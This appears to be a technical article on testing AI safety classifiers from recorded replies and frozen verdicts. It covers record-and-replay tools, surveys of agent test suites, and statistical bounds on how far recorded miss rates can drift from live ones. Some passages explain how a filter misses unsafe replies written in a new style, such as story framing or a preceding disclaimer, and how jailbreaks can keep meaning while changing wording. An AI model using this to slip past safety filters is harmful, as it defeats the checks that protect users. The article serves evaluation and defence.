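# Testing AI safety classifiers on recorded outputs and verdicts instead of live ones

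## What a recorded safety test is and why teams use one

A safety classifier labels a prompt or a model's reply as safe or unsafe. Companies use one with a chatbot or an AI agent so that the application can block a harmful reply before anyone reads it. The obvious way to test the classifier is to run it on some replies and check the labels. For some test suites, someone instead runs the classifier once and saves the replies and labels to a file. Every later test reads both from that file without running a model.

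A recorded test is fast and gives the same result every time. But the recorded file stays the same even though suppliers may replace the chatbot's model or the classifier. How much a team can learn about its current system from a pass depends on which parts of the system the test still runs.

### A chat filter with 200 saved replies

A shop might run a customer-service chatbot and use a filter to label every reply before the customer gets it. The language model that writes the replies is the target model, the one whose outputs somebody wants to check for safety. The filter is the safety classifier. It could be a small model trained for this one job, such as Meta's Llama Guard, or a general-purpose language model with a prompt that describes what to look for. A language model prompted to score or label another model's output is a judge, so a prompted filter is both a judge and a safety classifier.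 The label or score it gives to one output is a verdict.

In March the shop's engineers collect 200 replies, run the filter on each, and save the replies as recorded outputs and the filter's decisions as frozen verdicts. Later tests can reuse a frozen verdict without running the filter again. Two employees also read all 200 replies against the shop's written policy and find 40 of them unsafe and 160 safe. The filter flagged 34 of the 40 unsafe replies and missed 6, a miss rate (false-negative rate) of 15%. It also flagged 8 of the 160 safe replies, a false-alarm rate (false-positive rate) of 5%.

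Both rates describe the March filter on March replies. By October the chatbot may answer the same questions differently, which is target drift, and the filter may label the same 200 replies differently, which is judge drift. If the models run on somebody else's servers, either can happen without the shop changing anything. As a precaution, the engineers can request a pinned version, a model with a dated or hashed identifier that the provider intends to leave unchanged. They can also keep an anchor set of fixed outputs with fixed human labels, and rerun the judge on it at intervals to see whether the judge has changed. The shop's 200 replies with the employees' labels would make a decent anchor set.

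### Which arrangement catches which fault

The reply and the verdict in a test can each be recorded or new, which gives four combinations, one of them impossible. The table lists the combinations against five things that can go wrong in the shop's system. A parsing bug is an error in the code that turns the classifier's raw answer into a label. The threshold is the score above which the application treats a reply as unsafe. The policy is the written rule on what counts as unsafe, and for many classifiers it is part of the prompt.

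| Arrangement | Parsing bug | Changed threshold | Changed judge | Changed target model | Changed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay: saved output, saved verdict | Yes, if the file holds the classifier's raw answer | Only if the file holds scores and the shop's own code applies the threshold | No | No | No; at most an error because the request no longer matches the saved one |
| Re-scoring: saved output, live judge | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for old replies, once people have relabelled them |
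| Regeneration with live judging: new output, live judge | Yes | Yes, mixed with other changes | Yes, mixed with other changes | Yes, mixed with other changes | Yes, once people have labelled the new replies |
| New output, saved verdict | Cannot exist | Cannot exist | Cannot exist | Cannot exist | Cannot exist |

Replay means running a test entirely from saved outputs and verdicts, without calling any model. The application's own code still runs, including the parser, the threshold comparison, the branch that blocks a reply, and the logging. Suppose a programmer rewrites the parser to look for the word "safe" anywhere in the classifier's answer. Because "unsafe" contains "safe", the application now lets every reply through. A replay test catches this bug in a fraction of a second, because the 42 replies that the filter flagged in March are no longer blocked.

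Suppose the parser works, but the supplier has swapped the filter for one that misses half of all unsafe replies. The replay test still passes, because the file holds the verdict "unsafe" for the same 42 replies and the code still blocks them. The new filter never runs. A full replay test checks only the code around the classifier, so a build log line reading "safety filter: 200 of 200 passed" would give no information about the filter itself.

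Replay can test a change of threshold only in some cases. If the engineers saved numerical scores, they can count exactly how many verdicts on the March replies would change if they raised the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9, at no cost. Replay can't show the effect if they saved only the words "safe" and "unsafe", or if the threshold is applied inside the classifier's own service.

Re-scoring means running today's classifier or judge on recorded outputs. For the shop, this takes 200 calls to the filter. The replies are the same as in March, so any difference in the verdicts comes from a new judge model, a new prompt, new settings, or randomness in how the judge writes its answer. That makes a change fairly easy to trace. Testing a new policy takes more work because the employees labelled the replies under the old one. Until someone relabels them, the miss rate compares verdicts under the new policy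 with labels from the old one. Re-scoring also doesn't show what the chatbot writes in October.

The shop needs regeneration for that, which means giving the recorded prompts or conversations to today's target model and collecting new replies. Running today's classifier or judge during a test is called live judging. If today's target model also writes the outputs, the test is an end-to-end live test. This kind of test can in principle expose all five faults, but its results are the hardest to interpret. If the filter flagged 42 replies in March and flags 30 in October, the chatbot may have improved or the filter may have got worse, and the shop can't tell which from the count alone. The new replies also have no human labels, so the shop can't calculate a miss rate until people read and label them.

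The remaining combination, a new output with a saved verdict, isn't valid because a verdict applies only to the text that was judged. If the chatbot writes a new reply, the March label still describes the old one. A badly written program can attach that label to the new reply without crashing, because the customer's question is the same. Whether this can happen depends on how the testing tool matches requests to saved responses.

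### How record-and-replay tools work

A record-and-replay tool sits between an application and the API through which the application sends requests to a model. *Record-Replay System*, a documentation page for the open-source AI application server OGX, describes the mechanism in enough detail to follow each step. OGX was formerly called Llama Stack, and much of the material about its tests still uses that name.

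The tool patches the standard client libraries for OpenAI's API and for Ollama, a program that runs open models on a local machine. Each request then passes through the tool before it leaves the application, and engineers don't have to alter their test code. For each request, the tool writes out the method, the URL path and the entire body (the model's name, the messages, and settings such as temperature, which controls randomness) in a fixed format. It then computes a hash of that text, a short string that is in practice unique to it. The hash doesn't cover the server's name or the request headers.

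In record mode, the tool then sends the request to the real model, saves the request and response together in a human-readable file, and passes the response to the test. In replay mode, it computes the hash, looks up the saved response, and returns it without calling the model. If a reply arrives in pieces, as when a chatbot shows text word by word, the tool collects all the pieces before saving them and replays them in the same order.

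The matching is deliberately strict. A line break at the end of a message changes the hash, and so does a temperature of 0.7000001 instead of the recorded 0.7. OGX's developers argue that looser matching hides bugs, since a slightly changed test might silently receive the wrong saved response. They also list the order of parameters among the things that change the hash, but their own code sample sorts the parameters by name first, which should make the order irrelevant. According to Llama Stack's *Test Recording System* (2025), the hash has also included an identifier for the test since October 2025, so that two tests sending identical requests keep separate recordings.

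A test's mode determines what happens when it sends a request that has no recording. Llama Stack's code accepts four modes: live, record, replay and record-if-missing. Live mode calls the model each time and saves nothing. Record mode also calls the model each time, but overwrites any existing recording. Replay mode, the default, stops with an error when it finds no match. Record-if-missing mode reuses existing recordings and calls the model only when one is missing. The developers added record-if-missing along with the test identifier and planned to use it in place of plain record mode. Sycophant's *Recording Tests*, the guide to an Elixir library, describes similar modes under other names: replay by default, record what is missing on request, and overwrite everything on a stronger request.

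Record-if-missing is convenient, but each time somebody adds a test or edits a prompt, the new recordings come from whatever model is running that day, while the older ones stay unchanged. After a year, the folder may hold verdicts from several versions of the same classifier. A miss rate calculated over the whole folder would then not describe any single version.

Strict hashing prevents the shop's test from pairing a new chatbot reply with an old verdict, a combination that could never occur live. The request to the filter contains the reply it has to label, so changing one word of the reply changes the request's hash. The tool then finds no match, and in replay mode the test stops with an error. Changing the safety policy has the same effect wherever the policy is part of the prompt. For example, the Llama Guard request saved in Llama Stack's *Add new recordings for agents subdir* opens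 with an instruction to check messages against a safety policy, so editing that policy breaks the match. Engineers learn from the error that the request has changed, but not how the classifier rules under the new wording. If a supplier puts new weights behind an old model name, the request is unchanged, so the hash still matches and the test replays the old verdict without an error.

Not every tool is this strict. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* explains that cagent, a tool for running AI agents, replaces the random identifiers that OpenAI attaches to each tool call with uniform ones before matching, because otherwise no replay would find its recording. That seems harmless, but AgentLoom's *Testing & Replay* describes a riskier order of lookup. The tool first tries an identifier for the workflow step, if the caller has supplied one, then a hash of the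 messages, and returns a default response if neither matches. If a team gave its judging step a fixed identifier and the target model then started to write something new, the tool would return the old verdict for the new reply. The default response is awkward too, because whether a missing verdict counts as safe or unsafe depends on how the parser interprets a stock phrase.

When Llama Stack's safety tests run on recorded model responses, they test how the server handles a classifier's verdict. The server can run a classifier, which Llama Stack calls a shield, on the user's input and on the model's output, and it refuses the turn if the shield flags either one. fips-agents' *Configure Safety Shields*, a third-party tutorial, explains the set-up. One recording is for a test whose name ends in "output_safety_guardrails_unsafe_content", which uses a small Llama 3.2 model as the target and the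 one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 as the classifier. *Integration Tests (Replay)*, Llama Stack's script for automated builds, runs the integration tests in replay mode whenever a developer pushes code to the main branch or proposes a change to it. In those runs Llama Guard's verdict comes from the file, so the test would still pass if the live model had begun to label the text safe since the recording was made.

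The test runs the short stretch of code around the call to the classifier. This code sends the request at temperature 0 (according to a comment in the code, the default of 1 "is too high for safety"), strips stray spaces from the answer and passes it to a function that turns it into a decision. A change to Llama Stack's code shows why this test is useful. The developers moved the call to a different interface, which put the classifier's answer in a different place inside the response object. If they had made a mistake there, the shield would have read the wrong field. The change also added new recordings, because someone has to run the real model again when the code sends a new kind of request.

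### Why teams freeze outputs and verdicts

The people who build these tools start with the need for repeatable tests. A language model can answer the same request differently on two runs, so a test that compares its answer with a fixed expectation will sometimes fail even when the code has no bug. Programmers call such tests flaky and soon stop paying attention to them. Setting the temperature low doesn't reliably solve the problem. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which answers still varied at fixed low settings. In their note introducing the recordings, the developers of Llama Stack write that the system "treats inference as deterministic", where inference means running the model. This is false of language models, but it works well as a rule for testing a parser.

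Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, reach a similar position from software engineering. They record traces of an agent's run, replace the model with a stand-in that gives reproducible answers, and automatically check what the agent then does. In their case studies, this helped them diagnose faults faster and increased test coverage. They concede that their evaluation is qualitative and that a large quantitative comparison would be stronger evidence.

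Speed is easier to measure. The same Llama Stack note reports that tests of inference ran more than three times faster with recordings, and Docker puts a replay at milliseconds. Cost follows from the number of calls. If the shop's 200 cases each need one call to the chatbot and one to the filter, and the engineers' builds run 50 times a day, live tests would make 20,000 calls a day, nearly all of them to confirm that nothing has changed. Running the classifier in-house isn't free either. The fips-agents tutorial asks for a second graphics processor with at least 48 GB of memory for its Llama Guard option, and few teams will want to reserve one for every build. (The small version in the recorded test needs far less.)

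Avoiding the need for API keys in builds is probably another strong reason to use recordings. A live test needs a credential for the model's API, so the secret has to be placed in the automated build system, which in an open-source project may also run changes proposed by strangers. OGX's tests against Amazon's Bedrock service use a short-term key that expires after 12 hours. With recordings, a developer creates a key once and records the responses, and later builds need no credentials. *CI*, a guide to a small recording tool for the Python test runner pytest, adds that replay mode avoids unexpected charges, because a missing recording causes a visible failure where a more lenient tool would make a paid call without warning. Saved files can also leak secrets, so Sycophant's recorder removes credentials before it writes anything.

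Hand-written fake responses could provide most of these benefits. OGX's developers considered them but decided against them because real responses have complicated structures that keep changing, streaming is hard to imitate, and people writing fakes tend to leave out the odd cases that real services produce. These are good reasons to prefer recordings to fakes, but they aren't reasons to prefer recordings to live calls.

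Researchers use recorded tests to make their results comparable. If two groups test different classifiers on the same 200 replies, they can attribute the difference in their scores to the classifiers. They can't do this if each group collects new replies and the chatbot has changed in between. Hasan and colleagues describe benchmarks for AI agents as a means of "reproducible comparison under fixed conditions", but warn that a good score doesn't guarantee good performance once the inputs shift.

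Another reason, specific to safety and not listed on OGX's page, is that unsafe replies are rare. If a chatbot writes one in every thousand conversations, the shop would need about 40,000 new conversations to collect 40, and people would have to read through them to find those 40. A file of old unsafe replies provides the same number immediately. It also preserves replies that today's target model no longer writes, which a classifier may still have to check when a customer pastes in text from elsewhere.

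Comparability and the stock of rare cases are reasons to save outputs, but not verdicts. A team can still run today's classifier on saved outputs, and a paper that compares classifiers has to do so. Only repeatability, speed, cost and not needing API keys are reasons to save the verdicts too. These benefit the people who maintain the code, but they give no reason to think a saved verdict is still correct.

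OGX's page describes the result as "reliable, fast testing against real AI APIs", but a recording shows only how those APIs behaved on the day it was made. Red Hat (2026) describes what can go wrong later when OGX is used with vLLM, a program for serving open models. An interface layer can pass tool descriptions on incorrectly or drop part of the conversation's history, so the model receives a prompt in a form it was not trained to handle. Red Hat calls the result "no failing tests, just quiet accuracy loss". It recommends running an end-to-end benchmark through the full stack and comparing the scores with those from direct calls to the model. Red Hat is discussing tool calling rather than safety, but a classifier that receives a mangled prompt has the same problem, and a replay test would keep returning the verdict recorded before the damage. Many teams would presumably want to run replay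 tests on every change and live tests less often.

### What surveys of open-source projects found

Since 2025, several groups have studied public code to see how developers test applications built on language models. Hasan and colleagues did the most detailed study. They searched GitHub in June 2025 and kept 39 agent frameworks (libraries for building agents) and 439 applications that use them, all written in Python. The frameworks contained 15,964 test functions and the applications 110,891. The team sorted samples of 377 framework tests and 382 application tests by hand, according to how each test was set up and what it checked.

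Test doubles, which stand in for real dependencies, appeared in 23.9% of the sampled framework tests and 20.5% of the sampled application tests. Snapshot tests, which compare a result with a saved copy, made up 5.3% and 0.5% respectively. Live judging was almost absent. DeepEval, a tool that has a language model score the output during the test, appeared in none of the framework tests and 1.1% of the application tests, or about four functions. The researchers chose their sample sizes for a margin of error of five percentage points, so the 1.1% figure is imprecise, but live judging is unlikely to be common. Prompts were tested in around 1% of cases. Over 70% of the testing effort went to parts with predictable behaviour, such as tools and workflows, and less than 5% went to the part where the model plans what to do.

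Two features of the method limit what this shows about safety tests. First, the researchers counted only functions whose names start with "test_", in files named the same way, so a team that runs its judge every night in a separate evaluation script would be counted as having no live judging. Second, the category of test doubles includes both saved responses and invented ones. One test that Hasan and colleagues print in full loads a response in OpenAI's format from a file and feeds it to the code, which is effectively replay, but other tests in the same category may return a made-up string.

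Replay is good for testing the code around the model, which developers may not have tested well. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, looked at ten large agent systems, each with at least 10,000 stars on GitHub. They singled out the code whose behaviour depends on what the model returns, which includes parsers and the branches that act on a verdict. On average, the existing tests ran 44.27% of the lines of this code and 41.18% of its branches. The researchers also planted small artificial faults in it, and only 33.60% of them made a test fail.

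Coverage varied widely between systems. The tests ran 5.39% of the lines in question for RD-Agent, a system that automates research and development work, and 92.83% for the coding assistant Kimi Code. Ten systems are too few to show what is typical, but they do show that developers can test this code thoroughly and that several popular projects don't. Xiong and colleagues add that guards on tool use and policy were generally better covered than the code that coordinates agents, which is mildly reassuring for safety filters. They also wrote a tool that generates tests for such code and used it to find 122 bugs in the systems they studied. Developers had confirmed 69 of these by the time the researchers submitted their paper. Tests using saved responses could have exposed faults of this sort.

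The broadest count of safety tests comes from *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 157 open-source agent projects with at least 100 stars as of May 2026. Of these, 137 (87.3%) had conventional tests, and 95 (60.5%) had tests related to security or safety. Evaluations, benchmarks or something like red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system, appeared in 78 (49.7%). Only 8 (5.1%) had tests for prompt injection, jailbreaks or similar attacks. Prompt injection hides instructions in text that the agent reads, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. Safety classifiers often have to catch both. The researchers recorded whether a kind of test was visible in a project's files, which they note doesn't show that the test works.

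*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes the tooling for testing agents as immature, a common complaint in this literature. It calls for ways to replay an agent's past runs with enough determinism for regression testing, which means checking that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. It also calls for checks on the distribution of results over repeated runs. Replay can't provide those checks because it returns the same saved answer every time the test runs.

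These figures don't show what share of safety tests rely on recorded verdicts. Dai and colleagues put replayable response files in the same category as benchmark runners and adversarial prompts, so some unknown number of their 78 projects use replay. Xiong and colleagues measured which lines the tests ran, and a line counts as covered whether the verdict that reached it was live, saved or invented. The projects in all three surveys are public, mostly popular, and mostly agents; a company that runs a chat filter for millions of customers doesn't publish its test suite. At least one widely used project, Llama Stack, tests its safety shield from recordings by default. Nobody seems to have measured how common that is or how old the recordings usually are.

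## Theory: what a test on recorded outputs can establish

A team that tests its classifier on saved replies usually wants to know how well the classifier works on the replies the chatbot writes now. Statisticians have studied this kind of mismatch for more than twenty years, mostly to predict how a model trained on one kind of data will do on another. Their results give a limit on how far apart the error rates on saved and current replies can be. That limit depends on how much the replies have changed, which someone has to measure.

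### The risk on live replies and the risk on saved ones

Write $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for a reply. A loss $\ell(x,y)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the outcome is worse. For a filter, it can be 1 when the filter labels an unsafe reply safe and 0 otherwise. The average loss over many prompts and replies is the risk. Today's target model answers prompt $x$ with reply $y$ with probability $p(y|x)$. The replies in the file came from an older model, or from a mixture of models and people, with probability $q(y|x)$. That gives two risks:

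$$R_{\text{live}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[\ell(x,y)] \qquad R_{\text{rec}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[\ell(x,y)]$$

Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, calls the first kind of evaluation deployment-induced and the second corpus-induced. Razeghi argues from philosophy that principles such as "be helpful" and "avoid harm" often conflict or leave a case open, so a model has to settle the case, perhaps by asking a clarifying question, giving a tentative answer or refusing. An auditor can see which of these the model does only by letting it write its own reply, because whoever wrote a fixed set of candidate replies has already made that choice.

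Razeghi considers datasets that pair two replies to each prompt, and a loss that measures the chatbot's own misbehaviour. His mathematics only requires the loss to be bounded, so it applies equally to a filter's mistakes. He also assumes that the prompts are the same in both risks. A shop whose customers ask about heaters in October and garden chairs in March doesn't quite meet that assumption, and any change in the prompts then adds to the change in the replies.

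### The total-variation bound

The total-variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. To compute it for a single prompt, go through every possible reply, pick out those that the new model writes more often than the old one, and add up the differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\sum_{y:\,p(y)>q(y)}\big(p(y)-q(y)\big)=\tfrac12\sum_y |p(y)-q(y)|$$

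The two sums are equal because each distribution adds up to 1, so the new model loses as much probability on some replies as it gains on others. The distance is 0 if the models behave identically and 1 if they never write the same reply. Razeghi shows that the distance across many prompts is the average of the distances for the individual prompts.

The bound takes three lines to derive. The gap between the risks is

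$$R_{\text{live}}-R_{\text{rec}}=\sum_y \big(p(y)-q(y)\big)\,\ell(y)$$

Terms in which $p$ is smaller than $q$ are zero or negative, so leaving them out can only make the sum larger. In the terms that remain, $\ell$ is at most 1, so replacing it with 1 can only make the sum larger again. The result is exactly the total-variation distance. Swapping $p$ and $q$ covers the case where the recorded risk is the higher one, and therefore

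$$|R_{\text{live}}-R_{\text{rec}}|\le \mathrm{TV}(p,q)$$

Razeghi's version of the bound has a factor of 2 on the right-hand side. The factor comes from a result his proof uses for losses between −1 and 1, which need it, but the loss here is never negative, so the factor can be dropped. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (Siry, Webster and colleagues, 2020) removes the same factor from an older bound for the same reason.

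Tightening the bound further requires knowing something about the filter, because for any two models, a filter could miss exactly the replies that the new model writes more often than the old one. For that filter, the gap equals the distance.

### A filter that meets a new style

For an example with rounder numbers than the shop's, suppose a filter misses 5% of unsafe replies written in the old model's style. The new model writes some of its unsafe replies in another style, perhaps as a story or after a polite disclaimer, and the filter misses 30% of those.

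| Style of unsafe reply | Share for the old model | Share for the new model | Filter's miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100% | 60% | 5% |
| New | 0% | 40% | 30% |

The live miss rate is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 15%. The recorded test still gives 5% because every reply in the file is in the old style. If nothing else has changed, the distance between the two sets of unsafe replies is 0.4, so the bound allows a gap of up to 40 percentage points. The actual gap is 10 points.

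The bound is this loose because it allows for a filter that misses every reply in the new style. Siry and colleagues tighten it a little by treating the shared and the new replies separately. Their limit on the live error is

$$\lambda\,R_{\text{rec}}+(1-\alpha_\lambda),\qquad \alpha_\lambda=\sum_y\min\big(\lambda q(y),\,p(y)\big)$$

for whichever $\lambda$ gives the lowest value. Here that is $\lambda=0.6$. Old-style replies are 60% of the new model's output and the filter misses 5% of them, which contributes 3 points. The remaining 40 points assume that it misses everything else. The miss rate is then at most 43%, where the simple bound gives 45%, and that isn't much of an improvement. Getting any closer to the true 15% requires someone to find out how the filter does on the new style, and the file can't help with that.

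Drift can also lower the filter's live miss rate. If the filter missed only 1% of replies in the new style, its live miss rate would be 3.4%, and the recorded test would overstate it. The bound limits the size of the gap between the recorded and live miss rates but doesn't show which is higher.

The distance in this example covers only unsafe replies, because the miss rate is measured on those. Measuring the distance over all replies is an easy mistake to make, and it can hide a large change. Suppose one reply in a thousand is unsafe and the safe replies haven't changed. The distance between the old and new models over all replies is then 0.0004, which a team could reasonably call no change, even though the miss rate has tripled. The bound still holds over all replies, because missed unsafe replies rise from 5 to 15 in every 100,000 and the bound allows a rise of 40. Looking only at unsafe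 replies can also hide a change. If the new model wrote twice as many unsafe replies in the same style as before, the miss rate would stay at 5%, but twice as many unsafe replies would get through to customers.

### Why the distance is rarely known

The example gave the shares. For a real chatbot, we can't estimate the distance by collecting a thousand replies from each model and comparing how often each reply occurs, because a reply of a hundred words is close to unique. Even two batches from the same unchanged model would have few replies in common, so the estimated distance would be near 1 when the true distance is 0.

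According to Siry and colleagues, Ben-David and colleagues pointed out in 2010 that researchers can't estimate the distance efficiently from finite samples. The definition covers every possible set of replies, which is too many to check with a limited sample. *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, by Ben-David's group, replaces it with a narrower measure that counts only the differences a chosen family of classifiers can detect, and which researchers can estimate from unlabelled samples. This measure works less well if the family is very flexible, and Siry and colleagues doubt that the classical ways of limiting a family are enough for modern neural networks, which can memorise even random labels.

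A simpler version of the idea is to train a classifier to guess which model wrote a reply. If the test contains equal numbers of old and new replies, the best possible accuracy is $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$. In the two-style example, the best rule is to attribute the new style to the new model and everything else to the old one. That rule gets all of the old model's replies right and 40% of the new model's, or 70% overall, as the formula gives for a distance of 0.4. Any classifier that reaches 70% on fresh replies therefore shows that the distance is at least about 0.4. A classifier that does no better than chance shows very little, because a better one might have succeeded, so the method can detect drift but can't give the upper limit on the distance that the bound needs.

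All of this also requires new replies from today's model. A team that has only the file has no information about $p$.

### Other ways for the recorded figure to be wrong

Besides target drift, a test on saved replies has sampling error, which is often larger than teams expect. The shop's filter missed 6 of 40 unsafe replies, a miss rate of 15%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 30%. The other 160 replies in the file are safe, so they don't narrow that interval.

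The file also holds one reply per prompt, when the chatbot might have written something else on another try. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two effects. Data noise comes from having these questions and not others, and prediction noise comes from having this answer to each question and not another. Their variances add up to the total:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A]=\mathrm{Var}_x\big[\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[A]\big]+\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]$$

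where $A$ is the score and $\epsilon$ the randomness in the answer. With one saved reply per prompt, nobody can separate the two terms. Imagine 200 prompts that all tend to draw unsafe replies, and a 20% miss rate. Perhaps 40 of the prompts always produce a reply that the filter misses, or perhaps every prompt does so a fifth of the time. The file shows about 40 misses in both cases, with the same standard error of 2.8 points. In the first case the engineers have 40 prompts to investigate, and in the second a new recording would turn up a different 40.

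When Wang compared pairs of models, prediction noise was typically larger than data noise. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, the standard error from data noise was usually less than half that from prediction noise. All of his data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so safety verdicts may behave differently.

Scoring two filters on the same recorded replies makes the comparison between them more precise, because the difficulty of the replies affects both scores and largely cancels out of the difference. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models tested on separate questions would have to differ by about 11 points to be statistically distinguishable. On the same questions, 8 points are enough, and averaging over repeated answers lowers this to between 2 and 4. Re-scoring the shop's file with both the March filter and today's filter makes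 that comparison more precise for the same reason.

Judge drift is easier to limit than target drift. Let $d$ be the share of the saved unsafe replies on which today's filter gives a different verdict from the frozen one. On those replies, the miss rate can't have moved by more than $d$. Adding the effect of new replies gives

$$|\text{live miss rate}-\text{recorded miss rate}|\le \mathrm{TV}(p,q)+d$$

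For the shop, finding $d$ takes 40 calls to the filter. If 3 of the 40 verdicts have changed, judge drift accounts for at most 7.5 points on that file. A pure replay test makes no such calls, so $d$ could be anything. (Experiments that rerun or replace judges give an idea of how large it gets.)

The choice of judge matters as well, if a model supplies the safety score and nobody checks it against human labels. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judge models rate 141 replies from four chatbots to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. He then worked out where the uncertainty in the average score came from. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements over particular replies for another 16.7%. Rewording the judge's prompt made up less than 0.5% on its own. Leaving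 out the smaller terms, the variance of an average over $N$ replies and $M$ judges looks like this:

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{reply}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{M}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{reply}\times\text{judge}}}{NM}$$

A bigger file shrinks the first and third terms but not the second. With frozen verdicts from one judge, $M$ is 1. As the file grows, an interval that ignores the second term gets narrower, but the judge's leniency or strictness does not change, so the interval contains the true value less often. In Messing's safety and political-ideology applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than his corrected ones.

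His correction doesn't suit every test, because it treats the judge as one of several that could have been picked. He concedes that it is too cautious when the panel is fixed. The shop uses one particular filter and wants that filter's miss rate, so the differences between judges are closer to a warning about what could happen if the supplier replaced the filter.

Finally, the labels may be wrong or out of date. Messing's decomposition measures how consistent the ratings are, and he leaves the question of which judge is right to outside evidence such as human labels, which can also be wrong. Suppose the shop's employees marked four harmless replies as unsafe. If the filter passed all four, it actually missed 2 of 36 unsafe replies, or 5.6%. If it flagged all four, it missed 6 of 36, or 16.7%. Marking unsafe replies as safe can distort the miss rate more. The filter passed 152 replies that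 the employees considered safe, and if five of those were unsafe, it actually missed 11 of 45, or 24%.

A change of policy has the same effect on labels that were correct when people wrote them. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents a bound in which a separate term measures how far the rule behind the old labels differs from the rule behind the new ones. If the shop decides in June that medical advice counts as unsafe, that term grows even though neither the chatbot nor the filter has changed.

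### Zero misses in 200

A replay test reads both the reply and the verdict from a file, so its run-to-run variance is exactly zero. Its score can still be imprecise, because it depends on which examples are in the file. In Wang's example, two models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions, each giving the same answers every time, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. Rerunning the test will always give 50 and 52, but another 100 questions of the same kind could easily reverse the order, because the number of correct answers has a standard deviation of about 5.

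Suppose the shop collects 200 unsafe replies and the filter catches them all. If its true miss rate were $p$, the chance of seeing no misses would be $(1-p)^{200}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is 1.49%, so the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 1.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of unsafe replies gives nearly the same answer. Replaying the file 50 times a day doesn't change the limit, because the 10,000 passes still cover only 200 replies. Counting each pass as a separate reply would give an incorrect limit of 0.03%. The shop's March file holds 200 replies, but only 40 are unsafe, so zero misses on it would give a limit of about 7%.

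A limit like this also needs a specified population. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. The miss rate for the 200 saved replies is zero and needs no interval. The 1.5% limit applies to the wider universe they came from, which is the unsafe replies that the March chatbot would write to March customers, labelled by the March filter and judged against the March policy.

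The 1.5% limit holds only if the 200 replies are a random sample. If the engineers found them by looking through what the filter had flagged, zero misses was the only possible result, so it puts no limit on the miss rate. If they took ten replies to each of 20 prompts, replies to the same prompt resemble one another, so the true limit is higher than 1.5%.

For the limit to hold in October, the shop has to add the distance to it. With 40% of unsafe replies in a new style, the limit rises from 1.5% to 41.5%, not counting any judge drift.

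### Reweighting old replies

Since the old and new models write the same things in different proportions, a statistician might try to correct the proportions. Importance weighting multiplies each saved reply's loss by the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the old one, $w(y)=p(y)/q(y)$. A reply that the new model writes twice as often counts double. The average then comes out right, because the old probability cancels:

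$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[w(y)\,\ell(y)]=\sum_y q(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,\ell(y)=\sum_y p(y)\,\ell(y)=R_{\text{live}}$$

*When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) defines the weight this way for training, where weighting the loss on old data makes it an unbiased estimate of the expected loss on new data.

The cancellation fails if $q(y)$ is zero. In the two-style example, the old model never wrote in the new style, so the file has no new-style replies to weight. Each old-style reply gets a weight of 0.6, which gives a weighted miss rate of 3%, further from the true 15% than the unweighted 5%. Text is very high-dimensional, and *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that in high-dimensional problems the old data typically don't cover the new, which makes the method inapplicable.

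Rare replies cause nearly as much trouble as missing ones. If the old model had used the new style in 1% of its unsafe replies, each new-style reply would have a weight of 40, and a file of 200 would contain about two. If the filter caught both, which would happen about half the time, the estimate would be 3%. If it missed one, the estimate would be 23%, and if it missed both, 43%. These results average out at 15%, so the method is unbiased, but no single such file would give a figure near 15%. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) discusses a common compromise, in which the statistician raises the weights to a power below 1 to shrink the largest ones. A smaller power makes the estimate steadier but corrects less of the shift, and the best choice depends on things the statistician doesn't know, including how severe the shift is.

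Long replies make the weights worse. A language model's probability for a reply is the product of its probabilities for each token, or piece of a word. If the new model is 2% less likely to choose each token of a 300-token reply, the weight for the whole reply is 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.002. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) shows that most weights can end up close to zero, so that the correction vanishes in nearly every sample and is enormous in a few. The paper adds that API users often can't see the probabilities.

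Xiang and colleagues propose comparing meanings instead. They convert each reply to a list of numbers that represents its content, then weight the old labelled replies to bring them as close as possible to the new unlabelled ones. They use the weighted replies to correct the scores a group of small judge models gives the new replies. In one test, they used labels for other models' answers to estimate how often people prefer GPT-4's answers to those of other models. Their method was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 41 for importance weighting with weights estimated by a classifier.

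That is a large improvement, but it comes from preference judgements, and the guarantee depends on two assumptions that a safety team should examine. The old replies have to cover the same range of meanings as the new ones, and the judges' errors have to be similar for replies with similar meanings. A jailbreak may work because it keeps the meaning and changes the wording. In the two-style example, the method would match each new-style reply with the nearest old-style replies and use the judges' errors on those to estimate their errors on the new one, which could be quite different. The method also needs fresh replies from the new model, so it can't fix a pure replay test.

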